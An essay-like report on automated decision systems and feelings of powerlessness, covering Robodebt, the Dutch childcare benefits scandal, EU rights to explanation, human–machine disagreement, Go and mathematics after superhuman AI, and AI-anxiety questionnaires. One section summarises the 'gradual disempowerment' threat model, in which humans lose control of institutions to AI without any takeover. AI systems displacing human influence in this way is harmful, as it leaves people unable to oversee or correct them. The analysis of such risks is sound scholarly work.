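Murphy (2021), in the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes an automatic letter telling people that the tax office's figure for their income differed from theirs and asking them to confirm or update it by a certain date. If they didn't send enough evidence, the system assumed their income had been evenly spread and demanded repayment. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018)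 argued that the government was responsible for proving that a debt existed and had no legal basis for shifting that burden to claimants.

People who appealed could win. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The department kept using it, and neither appealed against these rulings nor applied them to anyone else. Rulings from the tribunal's first tier were not public, so the next person to get a letter was unlikely to know about them. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, but a royal commission later found that it had not considered the relevant law in those cases. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a key ruling, and that she told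 the commission nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

Terry Carney, a law professor, wrote some of the 2017 tribunal rulings against averaging. In *Australian Social Services Scandals*, Carney (2026) argues that Australian law now deals well with individual grievances about social security but still has no adequate answer to systemic harm. Robodebt is an example, because a claimant could get their own debt cancelled while the system went on producing the same kind of debt for other people. The system stopped doing this only after a test case in November 2019, in which the government agreed that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

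By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of the money out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission later made thousands of documents public. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Beach (2026) approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, on top of the A$112 million from 2021. The new settlement covers a claim that officials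 knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, though no trial tested that claim.

The court records also show that many people told Murphy they felt ashamed at being branded welfare cheats. Some had considered suicide, and one mother said her son had taken his own life after the government demanded a debt he did not owe. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with Robodebt, and the new settlement compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports the commission's finding that neither responsible department reviewed the whole scheme in response to the deaths.

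The 680 people who wrote to Murphy were objecting to the first settlement. They were about 0.1% of those the case covered, and they had chosen to write, so their letters show how bad the effects could be but not what proportion of the 433,000 suffered in the same way.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that officials could not see why an application had scored highly. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that the tax office also treated dual nationality as suspicious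 and stopped payments without giving reasons.

The model only selected people for checks, and the worst damage came from how the tax office treated them afterwards. Parents had to prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, and if they couldn't prove all of it, the tax office could reclaim the entire benefit. A parent who had received €9,000 and could not prove €300 of their share might have to repay the full €9,000. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Some families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, though some of those children might have gone into care even without the scandal.

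Australian claimants won appeals that the government ignored, while Dutch parents often lost theirs because, until October 2019, their highest administrative court accepted the rule that a parent with incomplete proof had to repay everything. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the judiciary had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*. Presenting the findings, the inquiry's chair, Van Nispen (2024), said that nothing could repair some victims' feeling that the rule of law had not applied to them.

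Compensation has come slowly. According to a government letter on the website of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, officials had assessed all 69,000-plus applications for redress by the end of 2025, and parents recognised as victims had received an average of €40,400. Not every applicant was a victim, and in a July 2026 letter the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), a junior finance minister, responded to press reports that the state may have overcompensated some people.

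### Simple systems and powerful institutions

Robodebt and the Dutch model, like the Arkansas algorithm that cut Tammy Dobbs's hours, were no cleverer than the people they affected. Robodebt used only division and subtraction, and a claimant could easily have found the error with a spreadsheet. The Dutch model was more complicated and harder to inspect, but it did one narrow job. Claimants were powerless because the state could demand proof they no longer had, take the money before the dispute was settled, and disregard rulings it didn't like. Human clerks following the same rules would have done the same harm to each person they dealt with.

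Human officials would have harmed fewer people than Australia's automated debt system did. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail" bias, in which one official's prejudice affects that official's cases, from "wholesale" bias, in which everyone goes through the same flawed procedure. Automation let the government send out dubious debt notices on a scale that would otherwise have required a huge staff, some of whom might have objected.

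Neither scandal provides evidence about what happens when a system can out-argue or outwit the people who oversee it.

### Giving up and fighting back

If learned helplessness described these workers and claimants well, most of them should have stopped trying. Some did withdraw. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report on Robodebt, found that the scheme had made people less willing to trust or deal with government services. But avoiding an agency that has invented a debt may be good judgement. Claimants would have become helpless like the yoked dogs only if they also gave up on later problems they could have solved, and apparently nobody has studied whether they did.

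There is plenty of evidence of resistance, including individual tricks. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees near the pick-up point, apparently so that the app would treat them as closest and offer them work first. American ride-hailing drivers have agreed to log off together at an airport so that the software detects a shortage and raises fares. These drivers had worked out by experiment what the software responded to, which is nearly the opposite of learning that nothing they do makes a difference.

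Drivers have also gone on strike over pay, and Donoghue describes unions in several countries organising against arbitrary deactivation. The British trip analysis was also a form of resistance, because drivers and union organisers helped to design it. The combined records of 258 drivers can show whether a bad week was due to a change in the algorithm or to slow business, which a driver can't tell alone.

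Robodebt's victims eventually won through litigation. Gordon Legal ran the class action on a no-win, no-fee basis, and Murphy thought nobody could have brought the case otherwise. In 2024 two class members applied to challenge the first settlement, and their application led to the much larger one in 2026. By then 531 people who had opted out of the case were asking to take part. This fits Maier and Seligman's revised theory better than the original one, since people became active again once action had visibly worked for someone, although they may also just have wanted the money.

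Resistance is easier to see than resignation because unions issue press releases and courts publish judgments, while someone who paid a false debt and never spoke of it leaves almost no record. Most of the successful resistance also depended on a group, a lawyer or a researcher.

### Rights to an explanation, a human and a challenge

European law gives people some rights that Robodebt's victims could have used. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the person express their point of view,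 contest the decision and have a human intervene. If a law authorises the decision, as is common with benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards of its own. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The word "solely" limits these protections. Dutch officials checked the applications that the model picked out, so the tax office could say that humans made the decisions. But courts can disregard token human involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and it ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. Even a sincere human reviewer may be a weak safeguard. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a previously reliable system began to give faulty advice, and every participant was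 to some extent too complacent to check it properly.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can demand a clear explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, even if a human makes the decision. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissing workers, allocating tasks based on their behaviour, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. Article 86 does not include a right to human review or to a different decision.

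In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The delayed duties include managing risks, checking training data, keeping records and providing for human oversight. The amendment also delays employers' duty to tell workers before using such a system on them.

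Until a court decides, it is unclear whether workers can already rely on Article 86. The European Commission drafted the delay to cover the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under that draft it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article defining them is in the part the Commission wanted to delay. An employer could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so it does not yet have to explain its decisions. A worker could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had meant to.

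Gig workers may get more protection from a separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to turn into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and gives workers a right to written reasons and a review.

The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by humans, an exclusion the GDPR does not have. Robodebt might have fallen outside the Act, because dividing a person's income by the number of fortnights is such a rule.

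The best evidence on whether these rights give people back a sense of control comes from a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), which tested the elements of Article 22(3) in an online experiment. Explanations and the chance to appeal both made decisions seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. A later study did find a benefit from human involvement, though it depended partly on who the human was, what kind of model they were using and where the data came from. As in most of this research, the outcome measured was perceived fairness rather than perceived control.

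Yurrita Semperena also interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, and found that people seldom contest a decision alone. They depend on officials who will talk to them and on outsiders who can help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) drew similar lessons. Its 57 recommendations include more face-to-face support, attention to the funding of legal aid, and a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision. It also recommended that agencies stop collecting disputed debts unless the law expressly allows them to continue, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings. Another recommendation would restore a six-year limit on recovering debts, which would help someone searching for a seven-year-old payslip more than an explanation of how the system calculated the debt.

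## When the machine decides better than people do

As a machine makes fewer errors about people, they have less ground for objecting to its decisions. Many of Robodebt's victims could show that the government had miscalculated their debts. A person facing a system that is nearly always right usually can't show that it made a mistake. They may have a lawyer, a right of appeal and a patient official to talk to, and still lose because their objection is probably mistaken.

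### The odds in a disagreement

Suppose a machine correctly answers 95% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan, and a person correctly answers 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to be wrong when the person is wrong.

When there are only two possible answers and the person and the machine disagree, exactly one of them is right. The machine alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of all cases, and the person alone in 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. So the machine is right in 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or about 83%, of disagreements. The table repeats the calculation for other machines, keeping the person's accuracy at 80%.

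| Machine's accuracy | Only the machine is right | Only the person is right | Machine's share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.0% | 24.0% | 37% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 50% |
| 95% | 19.0% | 4.0% | 83% |
| 99% | 19.8% | 0.8% | 96% |

The person judges as well in the last row as in the first, spotting 80% of the machine's mistakes. But against the machine that is right 95% of the time, the person makes nearly five mistaken objections for every correct one, and against the machine that is right 99% of the time, about 25. An official who has to read these objections might reasonably stop taking them seriously.

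The 83% is an average, and it applies to a disputed case only if both accuracy figures hold for that kind of case. A machine that is right about 95% of all applicants may do much worse with people who have just arrived in the country.

Errors are also seldom independent, because the same misleading record can mislead both the machine and the person. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, the person errs in 20%, and both err in a share *e*, then the machine is right in (0.20 − *e*)/(0.25 − 2*e*) of their disagreements. Under independence, *e* is 0.01. If *e* is 0.03, the machine is right in 89% of disagreements, and if *e* is 0.05, it is right in all of them, because the person makes every mistake that the machine makes. Even if the two never erred together, the machine would be right in 80%. Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. With *e* at 0.03, both are wrong in 3.7% of the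 cases where they agree, compared with 1.3% under independence.

Private information can help the person much more. In a disagreement, the odds start at 4.75 to 1 in favour of the 95% machine. To make them even, the person needs a fact that neither side has considered and that is 4.75 times as likely to turn up if the person is right as if the machine is. Against the 99% machine, it has to be almost 25 times as likely. A bank statement proving that a supposedly missed payment went through would easily be strong enough in either case. A sincere belief that one is good with money probably wouldn't be, since plenty of people who default also believe this. People know things about their own lives that are in no database, so a right to submit evidence remains valuable even when the machine is very accurate.

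The calculation doesn't apply to a dispute about values. Even if a system could predict almost perfectly how many hours of help would keep Tammy Dobbs out of hospital, that would not settle whether Arkansas should also pay for enough help to let her visit friends, and anyone who disagreed with the state about this would not be "probably wrong".

In practice, people may struggle to keep the two kinds of question apart. Fourneret and Yvert (2019), in *Digital Normativity*, argue that once an algorithm predicts better than any expert, its efficacy becomes the norm, and people may stop deciding for themselves what ends it should serve. They give the example of Belgian judges who use algorithms to assess whether a prisoner will reoffend. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation and that person reoffends, the judge has to answer for ignoring a tool that others consider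 objective. Judges may still overrule the algorithm, but the risk of blame could become so great that none do. Fourneret and Yvert offer no data on how often this happens. How much risk of reoffending justifies keeping someone in prison is a question of values, and a judge who always defers to the forecast has in effect stopped answering it.

### Lee Sedol and Go

For ten years, professional Go players have lived with machines that outplay them. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, played a match against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. Most experts expected Lee to win, but he lost four of the five games. He later said that AlphaGo had none of a human opponent's rhythm and that playing it was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall, according to Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*.

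Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the world's best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling* quotes him as saying in 2024 that losing to AI meant, in a sense, "my entire world was collapsing".

At an anniversary event in March 2026, Lee said he had known that an AI might beat him one day, but had not expected to be unable even to understand its play. Despite his 30 years' experience of Go, he now found it hard to question the AI's moves at all, according to SBS's *'알파고 대국 10년' 이세돌 "AI 바둑 실력, 신의 경지"*.

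Lee did win one game in 2016. At the same event, he said he would never have played its most famous move against a human and played it only to trigger a bug in AlphaGo. *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어* (김, 2026) reports that the move went against his beliefs about how to play. So a machine that was much stronger overall still had a weakness, but Lee could exploit it only by giving up the kind of Go he believed in. *Lee Sedol, with 10 billion won in career prize money* (Kim, 2026) describes a television appearance in which he said he had since lost to an AI that gave him a head start of a few stones, which made him "really angry". He later won a game in which the AI had 20 seconds to play and he had no time limit.

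Other professionals have become better players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these were more likely to be good than earlier novelties. The timing is consistent with AI causing these changes, though a historical comparison cannot rule out other causes.

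Lee himself finds this encouraging. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports that he calls the gap between himself and the current number one, Shin Jin-seo, the difference between heaven and earth, and says Go has shown how quickly people improve when they study AI. But Shin is still outclassed in most conditions. He lost the first game of a match against the program KataGo in July 2026, according to 이 (2026) in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. However, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that a human won a whole series.

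A player can therefore make better decisions than any earlier generation and still have less authority over what counts as a good move. Lee has compared learning from AI to looking at the answer sheet. Younger professionals may mind this less, since they never had the standing he lost.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Go players can still compete with one another, but in 2026 AI began to answer questions that mathematicians had hoped to spend years on. On 6 October the AI company OpenAI released 722 papers with full or partial solutions to more than 370 open problems. It later withdrew some of the papers because of mistakes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at its rival Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

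Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) collects reactions to the October release. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who holds the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Every major open problem he had mentioned in public had been solved overnight. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, compared his group's work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, and the release to a trillion-dollar company dynamiting the site, handing over the bones and driving off. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved less for the answer to her favourite problem than for the years she had expected to spend quietly thinking about it.

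Zaremsky's complaint fits the definition of control that Baratta and colleagues use. Let O be a solution to the conjecture and A be Zaremsky's decision to work on it. For four years, O was presumably more likely if he worked on it. Once a company can produce a solution in hours, O happens whether he works or not, so P(O | A) and P(O | not A) are almost equal. He has lost control of the outcome, even though he wanted it.

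The conclusion changes if the outcome that matters is mathematicians' understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Henry Yuen describes an AI solution to a problem he had left open in 2016 and always meant to return to. He was in awe of it, and pleased that it began where his own paper stopped. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he could not see why anyone would have tried that approach, and an hour of asking ChatGPT didn't help much. He also wondered what would happen once AI had solved the handful of problems he cared about most, because "it's not so easy to find a favorite problem".

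Mathematicians usually give up an objection when they hear a good argument against it. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin Chu recalls someone who had been arguing for an hour and conceded the moment they heard a valid argument. Someone who concedes this way learns why they were wrong. Alpöge's proof initially gave mathematicians much less explanation. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, and two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who said mathematics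 is about the question "why?" and the proof did not answer it. The proof was opaque in an unusual way, since anyone could inspect all of it and a computer could confirm it, but nobody could yet follow it.

Matt Baker was angry, in mourning and excited at once. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), he calls AI a fantastic tool for understanding mathematics, and he considers understanding the main point of the subject. But he thinks many mathematicians care most about the illumination that comes with proving something new. His colleague Josephine Yu feared that AI was "burning the ladders for the next generation", because students need time to struggle with problems.

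Much of the anger was at companies, which choose which problems to attack and when to publish. Twenty-five Fields medallists signed an open letter in September arguing that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their view that the effect on the field will depend largely on "the humans in control of this new technology". On that view, mathematicians are powerless partly because Claude and its rivals are so capable, and partly because nobody consulted them. A company could consult them without making its models any worse.

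The people Daily Maverick quotes spoke within two weeks of a shock, and many volunteered their testimony. They may not be typical, and some may feel differently in a year. Other people were already more cheerful. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen compares the idea that people will stop solving problems to the idea that they will stop dancing.

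### Threats to human distinctiveness

Lee and many of the mathematicians had built their lives on an ability that few humans and, until then, no machines had. The philosopher Günther Anders called the humiliation of being outdone by things we have made "Promethean shame", and Revue21's *Maths et IA* describes the mathematicians' anxiety as partly this shame. Psychologists study a related threat to human distinctiveness, which people feel when a machine seems to share the qualities that set humans apart.

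A robot's competence seems to be part of what makes it threatening. In an experiment by Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016), people watched a video of either a very humanlike robot or a more mechanical one. Among those told that such robots could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks, the humanlike robot seemed more threatening to jobs, safety and human identity than the mechanical one. Without that information, people found the two robots about equally threatening.

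People may respond by changing their idea of what makes humans special. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, found that people who had read about advances in AI saw qualities they thought machines lacked, such as morality and relationships, as more essential to being human. This could protect their self-worth, at least until machines appear to have those qualities too. It would be less help to a mathematician whose sense of self depends on proving theorems.

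Losing to a machine can also hurt less than losing to a person. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2019) found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but preferred a robot when the job was their own. Participants saw a robot as less threatening to their self-worth, though more threatening to their economic future. Most were only imagining the loss, and few had spent 30 years becoming the best in the world at something, as Lee had. So most people may find a machine's superiority easier to bear than Lee's story suggests, provided they can still earn a living.

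Hurt pride is also different from fear of extinction. Mike Winer left physics to work on AI safety at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in California. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* reports that a visiting statistician told him AI was solving problems in hours that the statistician had expected to work on for years. Winer replied that he had been through this too and that it hurts one's pride, but that he worried far more about everyone he knew dying.

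### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebels. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human wants fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Companies need workers, whose wages let them buy things. Nobody has seen a society without this dependence, so people easily overlook how much it protects them.

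If machines become better and cheaper at nearly all of this work, companies and states will depend less on people. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that does so may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. For example, if governments supported people who could no longer earn a living, those people would rely on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

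In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people could be richer and safer than today. They would still vote, but AI would draft laws and advise politicians, and citizens would find government decisions increasingly hard to understand or criticise. Checking those decisions might require more AI. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure basic necessities, perhaps because machines had outbid them for land and energy. This could lead to human extinction even if no system intended to kill anyone.

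In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) replies that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In their account, all the feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict and organised resistance, possibly before the most capable systems exist, and thinks these could slow, divert or reverse the process.

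The couriers and claimants who fought back support Jedlička's point, but their methods also show its limits. Ride-hailing drivers can raise fares by logging off together because the company needs drivers. If the cars drove themselves, logging off would achieve nothing. Strikes and similar resistance therefore only work while people's labor is still needed. Lawsuits and votes depend less directly on labor, although Kulveit and colleagues think governments would lose less by weakening them. The history of oil states leaves some room for hope, since Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one.

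Another possible reply is that capable AI could also work for ordinary people. A benefit claimant with an excellent AI lawyer might be much better off than Robodebt's victims, and millions of AI assistants could warn their users that institutions were becoming less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this could happen even if every system did what its user asked. For instance, an assistant might correctly advise each worker to accept a generous redundancy payment, but if they all accepted, they would lose their power to strike.

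The argument is a theory about conditions that have never existed, so it is hard to estimate how likely it is to be right. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to watch for the process, such as tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Their theory assumes that institutions still need people, so if it is right, people acting together have leverage now and may have less later. It therefore doesn't support a general feeling of powerlessness today. A person who disputes a fact with a machine that has much better judgment is right to expect to lose, unless they have new evidence. This narrower kind of powerlessness doesn't extend to deciding what the machine is for or who may use it.

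Feeling powerless would also be an unreliable warning later on. In relative disempowerment, incomes rise and services run smoothly, so people could lose most of their influence without noticing. Conversely, people who wrongly believe that resistance is useless could make themselves powerless by never attempting it. Jedlička describes a similar effect in which a false rumour can ruin a sound bank, because customers who believe it all withdraw their money.

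## Measuring anxiety about AI and recognising distress

Most research on anxiety about AI uses questionnaires. People rate how strongly they agree with each statement on a list, and researchers add up the ratings. The score depends heavily on which statements are on the list, so a person can be terrified of extinction and still get a low score for AI anxiety.

### The AI Anxiety Scale

Many studies use the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in 2019. To build a scale like this, researchers write more statements than they need and collect answers from a few hundred people. They use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike. They drop statements that don't fit any group, name the groups, and check whether the scores predict something else. Wang and Wang tested whether scores on their scale predicted motivation to learn.

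The finished scale has 21 statements in four groups, or subscales. People rate each statement from 1 to 7, so totals range from 21 to 147.

| Subscale | Statements | Example (paraphrased) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI products makes me anxious | 0.974 |
| Job replacement | 6 | I am afraid AI will replace someone's job | 0.917 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | I am afraid an AI product may get out of control and malfunction | 0.917 |
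| AI configuration | 3 | I find humanlike robots scary | 0.961 |

Later papers sometimes get these details wrong. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* gives sociotechnical blindness three statements and AI configuration four, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on cancer nurses, gives the reliability of AI configuration as 0.916. Published scores rule out three statements for sociotechnical blindness. In *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (Kahraman, Yüceler Kaçmaz and Akutay, 2026), 402 Turkish family doctors averaged 18.95 on that subscale, with a standard deviation of 6.44. With three statements, scores could only range from 3 to 21, and an average of 18.95 would limit the standard deviation to about 5.7. The reported figures are possible with four statements.

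Researchers also disagree about what sociotechnical blindness means. According to *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review (Jo, 2026), the term comes from Johnson and Verdicchio, who argued in 2017 that people become anxious about AI partly because they picture autonomous machines and overlook the humans involved. Other researchers have since described the subscale as measuring an inability to understand how AI works, or a sense that society is neglecting AI's consequences. Its statements are about misuse, unspecified problems, loss of control and robots becoming autonomous.

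Very little of the scale concerns extinction or powerlessness. Two statements, on loss of control and robot autonomy, come fairly close to the fears behind extinction scenarios, but no statement mentions everyone dying or covers whether the respondent could do anything about AI. An engineer who is at ease with software, but gives the maximum answer to all four sociotechnical blindness statements and the minimum to everything else, would score 45, far below the midpoint of 84. Someone with the opposite answers, who dreads learning new software, losing work and meeting a humanoid robot, would score 123.

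### What a high reliability shows

The reliability figures in the table are values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements on a scale. Its standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Wang and Wang reported 0.964 for the whole scale. With 21 statements, an average correlation of 0.56 gives 11.76/12.2, or 0.96. But a much weaker correlation of 0.30 still gives 0.90, because alpha rises with the number of statements.

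A high alpha therefore doesn't show that a scale measures one fear. Wang and Wang's figures imply that statements within a subscale correlate at 0.65 to 0.89 on average, but only 52 of the 210 pairs of statements belong to the same subscale. If the four subscales measured unrelated fears, the other 158 pairs would have no correlation, and the average correlation across all pairs would be about 0.19. Alpha for the whole scale would still be 0.83, which most researchers would consider good.

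For the scale to reach 0.964, statements from different subscales must have correlated at about 0.49. So people who worried about learning to use AI tended to worry about jobs and robots too. They may have had a single underlying fear of AI, or they may have been anxious people who worry about most things. Some people also tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and since every statement on this scale expresses anxiety, that habit would raise all the correlations.

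Alpha also varies between groups of people. In a pilot for *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, a Chinese translation of the scale had an alpha of 0.88. That implies an average correlation of 0.26 between items, less than half that of the original scale.

Comparing scores from different studies is harder still. Kahraman and colleagues combined five studies of 926 health workers and got an average of 59, which they call moderate. But they mixed scores from the original scale with scores from a 16-statement version, and some researchers offer five answers to each statement instead of seven. A score of 59 is low on the original scale but above the midpoint of 48 on a 16-statement scale with five answers. Chance could explain only about 1% of the variation among the five results.

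### Fear of a machine revolt

In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) measured something closer to fear of extinction. Between July and October 2024, they asked 1,151 adults in Türkiye to respond to 63 statements, adapted from earlier scales, with a score from 1 to 5. The sample was not random, because they recruited people through mailing lists, social media and paper forms in public institutions.

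| Dimension | Statements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to learn about AI | 8 | 4.03 |
| General AI anxiety | 16 | 3.70 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | 3.41 |
| Confidence with technology | 10 | 3.39 |
| "Technoparanoia" (surveillance and misuse) | 5 | 3.39 |
| Fear of a machine revolt | 3 | 3.03 |
| Job replacement anxiety | 6 | 2.88 |
| Avoidance of new technology | 5 | 2.86 |
| Discomfort with using AI | 6 | 2.79 |

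Uğur and Dursun call these nine dimensions of AI anxiety, but confidence and willingness to learn are not anxieties. Cronbach's alpha for all 63 statements together was still 0.931, but with that many statements, an average correlation of only 0.18 between them is enough to produce an alpha that high.

The average fear of a machine revolt was almost exactly at the midpoint, but answers were spread over much of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.24, so people were not simply indifferent. However, one of the three statements is that AI may one day act against human control. A person can believe this without being afraid, and a machine could act against human control without killing anyone. Fear of revolt had a correlation of 0.42 with job replacement anxiety, so the two shared only about 17% of their variation and a measure of one is a poor substitute for a measure of the other.

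Women scored slightly higher than men on fear of revolt (3.10 against 2.95), and people who had used AI for at least six years scored higher than recent users. Neither difference was statistically significant after Uğur and Dursun corrected for the number of comparisons. They found no meaningful differences between age groups on any dimension.

*Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory* (Li and Huang, 2020) presents an eight-part model of AI anxiety, tested with 494 questionnaires. Jo explains that existential risk is one of the eight parts, alongside matters such as privacy, bias and jobs, and that the model proposes four sources of anxiety: one's own bad experiences, other people's bad experiences, information, and uncertainty itself. Nobody has experienced extinction by AI or seen it happen to others, so only the last two can produce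 a fear of it.

### The Saudi study

For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They concluded that 96% had a fear of death related to advances in AI, and reported that 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness. They warned of a "psychiatric pandemic".

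The questionnaire adapted an existing test of existential anxiety, based on the ideas of the theologian Paul Tillich, by adding the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each of its 13 statements. People answered yes or no to statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Anyone already anxious about death would probably say yes to that statement with or without the added words.

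The answers from people who knew little about AI support this suspicion. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. They averaged 8.62 out of 13, against 8.65 for those who had tried ChatGPT. Of the 143, 97% counted as fearing death, and AI can hardly have caused that fear.

The figure of 96% also reflects a generous way of counting. Two of the statements are about death, and the published totals add up only if the researchers counted everyone who gave an anxious answer to either. By my own arithmetic from

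 the same totals, 168 people, or 56%, gave an anxious answer to both.

Some of the answers suggest that the wording confused people. For example, 82% said no to the statement "I know life has meaning", although the researchers had excluded anyone with a mental health diagnosis. The questionnaire was in English, and it is unclear what "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development, I know life has meaning" means.

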